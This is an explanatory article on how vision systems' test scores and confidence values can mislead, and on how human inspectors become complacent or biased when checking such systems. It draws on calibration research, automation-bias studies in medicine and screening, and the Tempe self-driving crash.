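InternVL3.5-8B scored almost nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B even though it called seven times as many defects normal. The smallest model avoided calling any defect normal by flagging most normal items as defective and giving no verdict on a fifth of the defects. Further training on power-line images cut the miss rates of InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B to 7.6% and 5.1%, respectively. It raised the smallest model's miss rate to 9.8% but cut its false-alarm rate from 70.1% to 0.4%.

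Test sets also tend to contain far more targets than real work does. In the power-line test, 37.9% of the items were defective, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that the rate on real lines is 10 to 100 times lower. This difference can change which system is better to use. If declining to judge carries no penalty, the smallest model in the table is a better choice than InternVL3.5-8B in the test when a missed defect is more than 1.8 times as harmful as a false alarm. If 1% of items are defective, a missed defect has to be about 109 times as harmful for the smallest model to be the better choice.

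A system's marks also look more reliable when targets are more common in the test than in actual use. If half the test images showed defects, 95% of the hypothetical system's marks would be correct, but on the line only 15% are. The remedy is to ask for the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, then use them with the site's own prevalence to calculate the share of marks that will be correct.

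A test with few targets can also hide a high miss rate. If a system misses none of n targets, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n. A system that catches all 30 defects in a test could therefore still have a true miss rate of one in ten. The invented line produces 30 defects in a third of a shift, but a site that sees one target a month would need two and a half years to collect that many.

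### How a network produces a confidence value

A network that sorts parts into "good" and "defective" typically calculates a raw score for each and converts the two scores into percentages. If g is the score for "good" and d the score for "defective", then

confidence in "good" = e^g ÷ (e^g + e^d)

where e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the scores matters. If g exceeds d by 4.6, the confidence is 99%. The formula has no term for how closely the image resembles the training images. The two percentages always add up to 100, so a photograph of a glove on the conveyor has to come out as some mixture of good part and defective part.

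Training tends to raise a network's confidence because, even after the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the training program can still reduce the measured error by widening the differences between scores. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) drew attention to this effect, reporting that confidence values became less reliable as networks made fewer classification errors. The paper linked the problem to the size of the networks and the way developers trained them, but did not explain why those changes improved accuracy while making confidence values less reliable.

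*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) explains how a network can be very confident about input unlike anything it was trained on. A ReLU network, a very common type, divides all possible inputs into regions and calculates its scores within each region by a linear formula. Far enough from the training data in any one direction, the input stays in a single region, and the difference between the scores almost always keeps growing with distance. Doubling a difference of 4.6 raises the confidence from 99% to 99.99%, although the training data provides even less evidence about the more distant input.

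This proof concerns extreme inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so confidence cannot grow without limit on real images. A part with a new finish is also much closer to the training images than the proof requires. One explanation for poor calibration under such ordinary changes, from *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), is that networks often use fine visual patterns as shortcuts, and a change of conditions alters those patterns most. Training networks to depend less on fine patterns reduced a measure of calibration error by 40% on one set of pathology images.

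*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) warns that a usually reliable system may confidently report a low risk of cancer in an unfamiliar case. A busy clinician may have no reason to question the result.

### Measuring calibration error

To measure calibration, testers sort verdicts into bands by confidence, for example 90–100%, and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of verdicts that were right. Calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band:

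calibration error = Σ (n(b) ÷ N) × |confidence(b) − accuracy(b)|

where n(b) is the number of verdicts in band b and N is the total. Suppose the invented system gives 1,000 verdicts on familiar parts, all at 99% confidence, and 990 are right. The calibration error is zero. The factory then introduces a new finish. The system gives another 1,000 verdicts at 99%, but only 800 are right, so the gap is 19 points. An inspector sees the same 99% on the screen in both cases.

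A pooled figure can hide such a gap. If the new finish accounts for 1,000 of 10,000 verdicts and the rest are as good as before, 9,710 are right and the calibration error is only 1.9 points. Good calibration also does not make a system useful. A system that passes every part on the line with 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because 99% of the parts are good, but it catches no defects.

Testers check a detector's confidence values by comparing them with the share of its boxes that are correct. An object that the detector overlooks has no box and no confidence value, so the calculation leaves out misses. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of calibration error for two detectors of the sort used in self-driving cars, one using cameras and the other using laser scans (lidar). When the data were altered by ten kinds of simulated disturbance,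 each at three strengths, the error rose from 8.6% to 13.0% for the camera detector and from 15.5% to 22.5% for the lidar detector.

In factory inspection, a classifier can become more accurate while its confidence values become less reliable. When Sapoutzoglou and colleagues increased the training images for their shaver-defect classifiers from 100 to 500 per type, the better classifier became more accurate, but its calibration error rose from 9 to 25 points. They used so few test images that both changes could be due to chance.

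Confidence is harder to assess in vision-language models that answer in words. Zhang and colleagues' models gave no confidence value, so the only sign of doubt was the answer "cannot judge". It was a poor sign because the models gave that answer about as often for normal items as for defective ones. The three models that received further training stopped giving it because it was never correct in the training examples, but they still missed some defects.

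Some vision-language detectors do give confidence values, and Penquitt and colleagues compared these with human judgement. They used the split in labellers' votes on each object to measure how ambiguous it was. For correctly located objects in everyday photographs, they calculated how much of a detector's probability would have to move between categories to match the votes. This share was about 38% for two of the three vision-language detectors, 75% for the third, and 25–47% for three conventional detectors.

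### Repairing confidence values

Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them into percentages. Developers choose the number that best fits a set of labelled validation images. With a temperature of 2, a difference of 4.6 between two raw scores becomes 2.3, and 99% confidence becomes 91%. The category with the highest score stays the same, so the method cannot correct a miss and, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, cannot reduce accuracy.

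The method assumes that the validation images resemble those in use. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new settings, identifies this assumption as the method's weakness. On the invented line, the confidence values are already right for familiar parts, so validation on those parts leaves the temperature at 1. The 19-point gap between confidence and accuracy on the new finish therefore remains. A temperature of 3.3 would lower confidence on the new finish to the correct 80%, but it would also lower confidence on familiar parts to 80%, when 99% of those verdicts are right.

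Beemelmanns and colleagues tested several repairs on the driving detectors, fitting each one to undisturbed data. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible than temperature scaling, replaces each confidence level with roughly the share of correct answers observed at that level. The method in the last row also measures how closely the network's internal description of an object matches those of correctly detected training objects.

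| Calibration error | Camera, normal | Camera, disturbed | Lidar, normal | Lidar, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 13.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Isotonic regression with familiarity | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Every repair lowered the error under disturbance, but none kept it as low as on normal data. The familiarity measure added little here, but it lowered the error from 5.1% to 3.6% when Beemelmanns and colleagues trained the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore.

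Adjusting scores also cannot help if the system no longer separates good parts from bad. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes this problem from shifts in the scores themselves, in software that looks for anomalies in images taken under altered conditions. One method lost 34.1 points of AUROC, 23.3 of them because its scores moved up or down with the conditions, which recalibrating for each condition could repair. Another lost 29.6 points, 22.7 of them because it separated normal images from anomalous ones less well within each condition, which recalibration cannot repair.

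An ensemble is a group of networks, trained from different random starting points, whose answers the software averages. If the networks disagree about an image, the average confidence falls. The method depends on the networks making different mistakes. If five networks are trained on the same images, and none of those images shows a hairline crack, all five may pass a cracked part with high confidence.

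Averaging can also cause problems. In the driving study, an ensemble of six had calibration errors of 9.1% and 16.0% on normal data, slightly worse than a single detector without repair, and it was less accurate. The software had to match boxes from different networks that belonged to the same object, and it often merged neighbouring traffic cones or barriers. The study did not report the ensemble's results under disturbance. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an earlier study devoted to comparing such methods under shift, using a large set of classification tests.

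Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify images unlike the training images. The simplest version flags any image on which the network's confidence is low, but it misses unfamiliar images that receive high confidence. To address this, Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on artificial inputs far from the training data. They report that this worked well without raising the error rate on ordinary test images. Other versions measure familiarity separately from confidence, as in the last row of the table.

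The system can judge an unfamiliar image correctly. If a detector flagged all 1,000 parts with the new finish, it would flag 800 correct verdicts along with the 200 wrong ones. The detector may also fail to flag a hairline crack on an otherwise ordinary part, because almost everything in the image is familiar.

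## Why workers stop checking what the system clears

When test scores and confidence values don't reveal a vision system's misses, inspectors have to find them by checking the parts it cleared. But almost every cleared part they check turns out to be good, so they see little reason to keep checking. If they skip a defective part, it leaves the factory and they don't see the consequences. Over weeks, they shift their time and attention to the parts the system marks.

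### Competition for attention

Early experimental evidence of this effect comes from a flight simulation described in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In four 30-minute sessions, 40 participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

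After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the changing one. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very well, and the routine's reliability made no difference. A vision system that performs about the same every shift resembles the constant routine, and an inspector with a queue of marked parts resembles the participants who also had to fly. But the simulated aircraft malfunctions that participants watched for may be easier to see than a hairline crack, so giving an inspector nothing else to do might help less than it did in the simulation.

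*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review traced automation bias partly to the same attentional processes as complacency. An inspector who has stopped looking closely at cleared parts is less likely to see evidence that the system is wrong.

Eye-tracking studies support the attentional account. Merritt and colleagues cite research in which operators who missed an automated system's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed its work. In two other studies, researchers moved that display to the centre of the screen, but complacency persisted. A more prominent "cleared" panel may therefore do little to help an inspector who is focused on other work.

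In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose a different mechanism, that attentional capacity shrinks when work demands little. If they are right, taking other tasks away from an inspector could make checking worse. The strong single-task performance in the flight simulation counts against this, but a 30-minute session is weak evidence of how well someone checks in the seventh hour of a shift.

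People keep watching where they expect trouble. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which require constant supervision. A keyword count of the transcripts found 138 passages about drivers stepping in because the system had failed or they expected it to, and 19 about drivers who had failed to monitor it. The drivers volunteered through online forums and described their own behaviour, so they may have been unusually attentive or made themselves sound so. Expecting trouble only helps with familiar kinds of failure. An inspector who knows that the system struggles with glossy parts can recheck those, but has no warning about a type of defect that nobody realises it misses.

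### When checking less is reasonable

If a system is usually right and other work is pressing, a person who checks it less may be making a good decision that occasionally turns out badly. Whether that person is complacent depends on the proper rate of checking. By one simple standard, a check is worth making when

p × c × L > k

where p is the chance that a cleared part is defective, c is the chance that the inspector catches the defect by looking, L is the cost of letting it escape, and k is the cost of the check.

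Suppose the inspector on the invented line catches 70% of the defects in the cleared parts and costs the factory $36 an hour, or 10 cents per ten-second check. Checking all 9,415 cleared parts would cost about $940 and find seven defects, or roughly $135 per defect. The inspector is right to leave the cleared parts alone if an escaped defect only costs the factory a $50 replacement, but if it costs $1,000, the factory should pay for the checks, even though they need several inspectors.

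p can change without the inspector knowing. When the share of defects on glossy parts rises from 10% to 40%, the hypothetical system misses 25 defects a shift instead of 10. Finding each defect among the cleared parts now costs about $54, so checks that used to waste money may be worthwhile. An inspector who checks no cleared parts cannot discover this. Some checks are therefore worth making for what they reveal about the system, even when the defects they catch would not cover their cost.

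An inspector with a quota may benefit from skipping a check and moving on to the next marked part, while a missed defect harms the factory or its customers. Skipping the check can therefore be rational for the inspector but bad for everyone else. In that case, changing the quota would help more than telling the inspector to concentrate.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a standard of this kind to a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model calculated how often an operator should look at each task, and the best pattern was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. In previously published data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the model's best pattern, which seems to support the claim that they were complacent. But they became more efficient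 over time, and growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

People may therefore monitor poorly partly because they are still learning how to divide their attention. This result depends on the penalties used in the model for looking and for missing a failure. A factory would have to estimate these penalties for its own work before using such a model to judge an inspector.

### When targets become rare

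The system also makes the remaining search harder by removing most of the defects. On the invented line, 1% of all parts are defective, but only 0.1% of the cleared ones are. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect in the laboratory by having people search for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of displays. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reports miss rates of 7%, 16% and 30%, respectively. These people had no automated aid, so rarity alone can produce misses that look like complacency.

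Wolfe's explanation is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before they report one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reviews eye-movement studies in which searchers looked at fewer objects per display as targets became rarer. The demand for more evidence affects people who do look at the target. An inspector who rarely finds a defect in a cleared part has good reason to think that a faint line is a scratch, and will usually be right.

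Most of the change in performance comes from this greater reluctance to report a target, according to earlier research reviewed in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). People's ability to tell targets from harmless items changes much less. This matters for training because an inspector can know what a crack looks like and still pass one.

The effect also appears in professional work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancer appeared in only about 1% of the images the radiologists read. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a single session of about three hours.

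The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the later session. All six readers in the session found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, although that difference could be due to chance.

The two readings differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that their decisions would not affect patients. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful, so the comparison would understate the effect of prevalence. But people who know they are being tested may also try harder.

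Feedback may determine how strongly rarity affects an inspector. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they were told after each answer whether it was right. Because targets were rare, they kept being told that "nothing there" was correct. A factory inspector who gets no feedback on cleared parts might therefore be less affected than people in the laboratory studies were. But the radiologists in the hospital study weren't told whether their "normal" verdicts were right, and they still missed 30% of the cancers.

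Workers sometimes use automated marks when searching for rare targets. Kunar trained students with no medical background to look for cancerous masses that she had pasted into real mammograms. In each of two conditions, each student saw 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a mass. The software marked 60 of the masses correctly, marked the wrong place in 20 images and left 20 masses unmarked. Students missed the fewest masses when the mark was correct, more when it was in the wrong place, and the most when there was no mark.

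Kunar interprets this as over-reliance on the software. Her earlier experiments, which included searches without software, support this interpretation, because misses rose sharply when the software failed to mark a target. But about 26% of the marked images contained a mass, compared with 3% of the unmarked ones. A student who noticed this pattern would have reason to search unmarked images less thoroughly and to doubt faint masses in them. It is therefore hard to tell whether students missed masses because they relied too much on the software or because masses were rare in unmarked images.

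People may search less thoroughly when they expect software to help. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people searched an image alone before the software's marks appeared. In this first search, they covered less of the image than people who expected no marks. An inspector who looks first and sees the system's verdict afterwards may therefore be relying on the system even during the first look.

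Studying airport officers would be a better guide to professional inspection than studying students. CASRA has recorded officers' eye movements as they searched X-ray images with and without automatic marks for weapons, but it has not announced the results.

### Working beside a machine

People may also put less effort into a task they share with someone else, an effect known as social loafing. It is strongest when nobody can identify each person's contribution and when a colleague already does the job well. Both conditions are common when an inspector checks parts after a reliable vision system.

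Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, tested this with 42 students who searched pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. About half worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards and marked defects in red, but the researchers had placed the marks themselves. Everyone saw the same 320 boards in four rounds, with 24 defects in each round. The marks were perfect for three rounds, but in the fourth the researchers left five defects unmarked.

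Students working with the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five defects, compared with 4.23 for students working alone. Yet both groups used a small movable window to uncover about the same area of each board, and spent about the same time on it. They also reported similar effort and a similar sense of responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept searching the boards but paid less attention to what they uncovered.

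This does not fit well with the view that people check less because they have weighed the time and effort of checking against its benefits. The students with the robot had already spent the time, so their inattention saved them only mental effort. The result also means a factory cannot measure checking by counting the parts an inspector opens or timing how long each one stays on the screen.

However, the evidence for the difference is borderline. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives 0.058, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The test also involved only five missed defects. The statistical comparisons of search time and area left out the fourth round, the only one in which the robot failed.

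Kathleen Richardson, a professor of ethics, disagrees that the students were treating the robot as a teammate. In an article republished by SHRM, a human resources association, she argues that workers have always let a tool do what they think it can do, and that a bonus for spotting errors would make them try harder. The experiment cannot settle this because no group worked with marks from ordinary software. The practical problem is the same either way, but a bonus would be a cheaper remedy than redesigning the team.

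A later experiment found much less loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes people searching noisy images for a rare letter E. Some worked alone, some believed they were the first of two inspectors, and others were second and saw what they took to be a human partner's marks. Those marks were correct for three rounds and then stopped, leaving nine letters unmarked in the last round. Second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine on average, compared with 3.21 for people working alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. First inspectors found 4.00, and a pair found 6.06 between them.

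The results may differ from those with the circuit boards partly because the partners failed in different ways. All of the human partner's marks disappeared, and the second inspectors searched slightly more of each image in that round, perhaps because they noticed. The robot still marked 19 of 24 defects in the fourth round, so there was little sign that anything had changed. If a vision system started to miss one type of defect, the failure would be similarly hard to notice.

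Competing tasks may matter here too. Cymek compares the result with her earlier study of simulated chemical production, where people had two other tasks besides quality control. Second inspectors in that study checked considerably less after seeing that the first inspector was reliable. The two studies differed in several other ways, but the pattern fits the flight simulation, where people overlooked failures only when they had other tasks.

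### How many defects still escape

If m is the share of defects that the system misses and c is the share of those misses that the worker catches, the share that escapes both is

escaped defects = m × (1 − c)

On the invented line, the system misses 10% of defects (m = 10%). An attentive inspector who catches 70% of those misses lets 3 of every 100 defects escape, while a complacent one who catches 30% lets 7 escape. Both do much better than an inspector working without the system who finds 70% of all defects and lets 30 escape.

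| Invented example: defects escaping, out of 100 | System misses 2% | System misses 10% | System misses 25% | System misses 43% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker catches 70% of misses | 0.6 | 3 | 7.5 | 12.9 |
| Worker catches 30% of misses | 1.4 | 7 | 17.5 | 30.1 |
| Worker catches 10% of misses | 1.8 | 9 | 22.5 | 38.7 |

The worker and system together do worse than the worker alone once the share of defects the system misses, m, exceeds 0.30 ÷ (1 − c), where c is the share of those misses the worker catches. For a worker who catches 30% of them, the threshold is 43%. If the system misses fewer than 30% of defects, the two together do better even if the worker never checks a cleared part.

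Better training data can outweigh greater complacency. If new images cut the system's miss rate from 10% to 2%, and the inspector responds by catching only 10% of the defects the system still misses, 1.8 of every 100 defects escape, compared with 3 when the system was worse and the inspector was attentive.

But the improvement leaves the factory more exposed if the system later gets worse. Suppose a new finish raises the system's miss rate from 2% to 25%. An inspector who still catches only 10% of the misses would let through 22.5 of every 100 defects, up from 1.8. One who catches 70% would let through 7.5. Complacency lets few extra defects escape while the system works well, so a factory may not discover how complacent its inspectors are until the system fails.

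In the circuit-board experiment, the robot missed 5 of 96 defects, and the students working with it caught an average of 66% of those five. If they accepted all the robot's correct marks, they would have missed an average of 1.7 defects. Students working alone missed about a fifth of all defects, or 19 of the 96. Students with the robot were therefore worse at finding the defects it missed, but together they would still have let through far fewer. The researchers chose the robot's accuracy, so the result doesn't show how well a real system would do.

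The formula assumes that the worker confirms every correct mark. With c at 30%, an inspector who also dismissed one correct mark in five would let 25 defects escape instead of 7, not far below the 30 that an inspector working alone would let escape. A mark in the wrong place could have the same effect. The formula also treats every defect as equally harmful and leaves out the effects of false alarms.

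This may be why experiments find that poor aids do harm at higher accuracy than the formula suggests. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which automation less than about 70–75% reliable could leave people worse off than having none. A miss rate of 43% means a hit rate of 57%, but this is not directly comparable with the 70–75% threshold, because reliability in such studies usually covers false alarms as well as misses.

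The value of c also depends on which defects the system misses. Suppose 80 of the 100 defects are easy to spot and 20 are hairline cracks, and an attentive inspector catches 80% of the easy defects and 30% of the cracks. Working alone, this inspector finds 64 easy defects and 6 cracks, or 70 in all. If the system's 10 misses are all hairline cracks, the same inspector catches only 3 of them, even when searching just as carefully.

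In this case c is 30% even without complacency. A factory that found such a low figure might blame inattention when the inspector and the software both have trouble detecting the same defects. To tell which is the cause, it would have to measure how often inspectors find those defects when they work without the system.

Cymek gives the standard calculation that two independent checkers who each find 70% of targets will together find 91%. Her pairs of inspectors came close to the rate expected of independent checkers when they couldn't see each other's marks. People working alone found 40% of the letters, so two independent searchers would be expected to find 64%, and pairs found 71%. An inspector who sees the system's verdict before looking is not independent in this sense.

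### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash shows how failures by software, a worker and an employer can combine. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

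The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the perception software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It never classified her as a pedestrian. More varied training images might reduce errors of this kind.

Some of the faults were in the rules that Uber's engineers had built around the classifications, and better images would not have corrected them. Whenever an object's category changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it did not predict that Herzberg was crossing into the vehicle's lane. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the system detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, a rule meant to prevent needless emergency manoeuvres delayed its response by a second. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency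 braking while the test system was driving.

The operator had been watching a television show on a phone and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She chose this competing task, unlike the fuel management in the flight simulation, so the crash is weak evidence that automation dulls the attention of someone who is trying to monitor it.

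The Uber case is stronger evidence about supervision. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Its managers could review recordings of operators at work but rarely did. The NTSB found that poor oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency contributed to Herzberg's death.

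## What wrong marks and suggestions do to a worker's judgement

Wrong marks from the software can lead workers to misjudge an image even when they look at it closely. An inspector may mistake a harmless scratch for a crack because the software marked it. If the mark is in the wrong place, the inspector may stop searching before reaching the real defect. After hundreds of false alarms, the inspector may also dismiss a correct mark. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and airports, so the size of these effects in factories is uncertain.

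### Accepting a wrong suggestion

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that can burst. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial product and once without. Ten of the scans had false marks. The table shows how the radiologists judged the falsely marked places, with three radiologists and 30 judgements in each group.

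| Group | "Certainly no aneurysm", without marks | "Certainly no aneurysm", with marks | Follow-up MRI advised, without marks | Follow-up MRI advised, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Qualified radiologists | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Specialists in brain imaging | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

Only the trainees' judgements changed significantly. A trainee who moved from "certainly not" to "likely not" had not fully accepted the mark, but the trainees also advised 12 more follow-up scans for aneurysms that did not exist. Their readiness to follow marks also helped them find real aneurysms. They found 69% on their own and all of them with the software, while the specialists found 94% on their own.

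The researchers probably encouraged the radiologists to accept the marks by first showing them five correct ones to build trust, then telling them to look at the marks before the original images. With three people in each group, individual habits could also explain part of the difference. Some workers may also follow a mark without believing it. Two radiologists said the legal risk would make them feel compelled to follow up a mark they doubted.

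Experience gave less protection in an experiment on mammograms. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested radiologists who saw a suggested category for each image on the standard scale for grading suspicion of cancer. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, and those at every level of experience chose the correct category significantly less often when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had simulated the AI system and given it a high error rate, so the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists would see wrong suggestions at work.

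*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used imperfectly trained software. It did well on laboratory test images of arms and hands but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. For one abnormal examination, it gave the wrong verdict with 99.3% confidence. The 94 participants were students and qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each judged three examinations, first alone and then after seeing the software's heatmap, verdict and confidence.

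| Correct judgements | Alone | After the software's output |
|---|---|---|
| Students, software right | 44.3% | 57.3% |
| Students, software wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers, software right | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| Qualified radiographers, software wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% |

Even this poor system raised overall accuracy from 52% to 61%. Accuracy rose when the software was right and fell when it was wrong, but only the rise was statistically significant. Many participants looked at the X-rays on their phones, which may explain their low accuracy without the software. Participants' average trust in the software fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale, although nobody told them which of its results were wrong.

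### Moving towards the software's answer

A wrong answer can mislead a worker who does not adopt it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the participants repeated the task while the screen showed an estimate from real software. The software made substantial errors on about half of the images, partly because the images differed from those it was trained on.

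Psychologists use "anchoring" for the pull that a number exerts on a later estimate. A simple model of it is

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × software's estimate

where w is the weight the person gives the software, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting its answer. When Rosbach and colleagues fitted a similar model to the 560 aided estimates, the software's weight was 0.44 and that of the participant's own earlier estimate was 0.55. The software's weight was 0.41 when participants had unlimited time and 0.48 when they had ten seconds.

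A compromise between the pathologist's estimate and the software's can still change a decision. In this task, direct DNA sequencing was reliable only if at least 25% of the cells were tumour cells. Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates 20% and the software gives 40%. If the pathologist gives the software's figure a weight of 0.44, the final estimate is 29%, so the sample goes for sequencing and the test may miss a mutation.

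Participants moved to the software's side of the 25% threshold 67 times, correcting a wrong judgement in 29 cases and abandoning a correct one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 aided estimates to get an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 include estimates where the software was right or the participant had already been wrong, so the rate is higher among cases where the participant was initially right and the software was wrong. Time pressure did not make reversals of correct judgements more common, but it raised the average error in those estimates from 19 to 28 percentage points.

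Across all images, however, the software reduced the average error in people's estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with one. Moving about halfway towards another estimate is sensible if the two are independent and equally accurate, so a weight of 0.44 is not in itself evidence of bias. The problem is that people give the software nearly the same weight on images where it does badly.

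### Influence or shared error

People may agree with a wrong suggestion because they would have made the same mistake without it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without software, four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the software and 91.7% with it. The software was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings that used it.

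| Readings with a wrong suggestion | Number |
|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the suggestion, and the pathologist had been wrong alone | 81 |
| Final diagnosis matched the suggestion, but the pathologist had been right alone | 12 |
| Final diagnosis was correct | 26 |
| Final diagnosis was wrong in another way | 1 |

The final diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 93 of 120 readings (78%), but in 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the software. The 78% therefore overstates automation bias, because the software and the pathologists had trouble with the same cases.

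A better measure of influence counts only judgements that the person got right alone. There were at most 39 of these among the 120 readings, and 12 of them became wrong, so wrong suggestions overturned at least 31%. As a share of all aided readings, the same 12 reversals come to only 0.2%. That share is the product of three quantities:

share of all judgements overturned = e × r × f

where e is the share of items on which the software is wrong, r is the share of those items that the worker would judge correctly alone, and f is the share of those correct judgements that the wrong output overturns. Only f describes how strongly a wrong suggestion sways people. The 7% in the tumour-cell experiment and the 0.2% in the lung study are comparable measures of the whole product, and much of the difference probably comes from e. The lung software was wrong in 2.3% of readings, while the tumour-cell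 software was unreliable on about half of its images.

The value of r depends on whether people and software tend to get the same items wrong. In the lung study, pathologists working alone were right in at most 33% of the readings where the software was wrong, compared with 83% overall. In the radiography study, participants working alone were right more often when the software was wrong (62% of judgements) than when it was right (49%). Workers have more to lose from following the software in cases like the radiography study, but they are also better able to correct it.

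Even f can overstate the software's influence, because people sometimes change their minds between readings. In the lung study, at least 19 diagnoses went from right to wrong even though the software's suggestion was right. To measure such changes, researchers could ask people to read the same images twice without software and calculate the share of correct judgements that become wrong. Subtracting that share from f would give the effect of the wrong output. The lung and tumour-cell studies had only one unaided reading, so their data don't allow this correction.

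Comparing overall results with and without software, as in the aneurysm table, largely avoids the problem because random changes in each direction tend to cancel out. Researchers still need to balance the order of the two readings, or practice could look like an effect of the software.

Software can also do harm when it agrees with a mistake the worker has already made. A pathologist who is unsure about a diagnosis might ask a colleague for a second opinion, but not if the software appears to confirm it. The pathologists' average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10 with the software. Guo and colleagues do not show whether confidence also rose in the 81 readings where both the pathologist and the software were wrong.

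### When people doubt software more than colleagues

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, compared the influence of software with that of human colleagues. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reader had drawn boxes around suspicious areas. The first reader was either commercial software or one of five other radiologists. The four radiologists could keep, remove or add boxes. Their odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the software as when it came from another radiologist.

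This might only mean that the software's mistakes were easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63% of its false marks on large, benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. If the human first readers' mistakes were less obvious, second readers would have corrected a smaller share of them even while trusting the software and the first readers equally.

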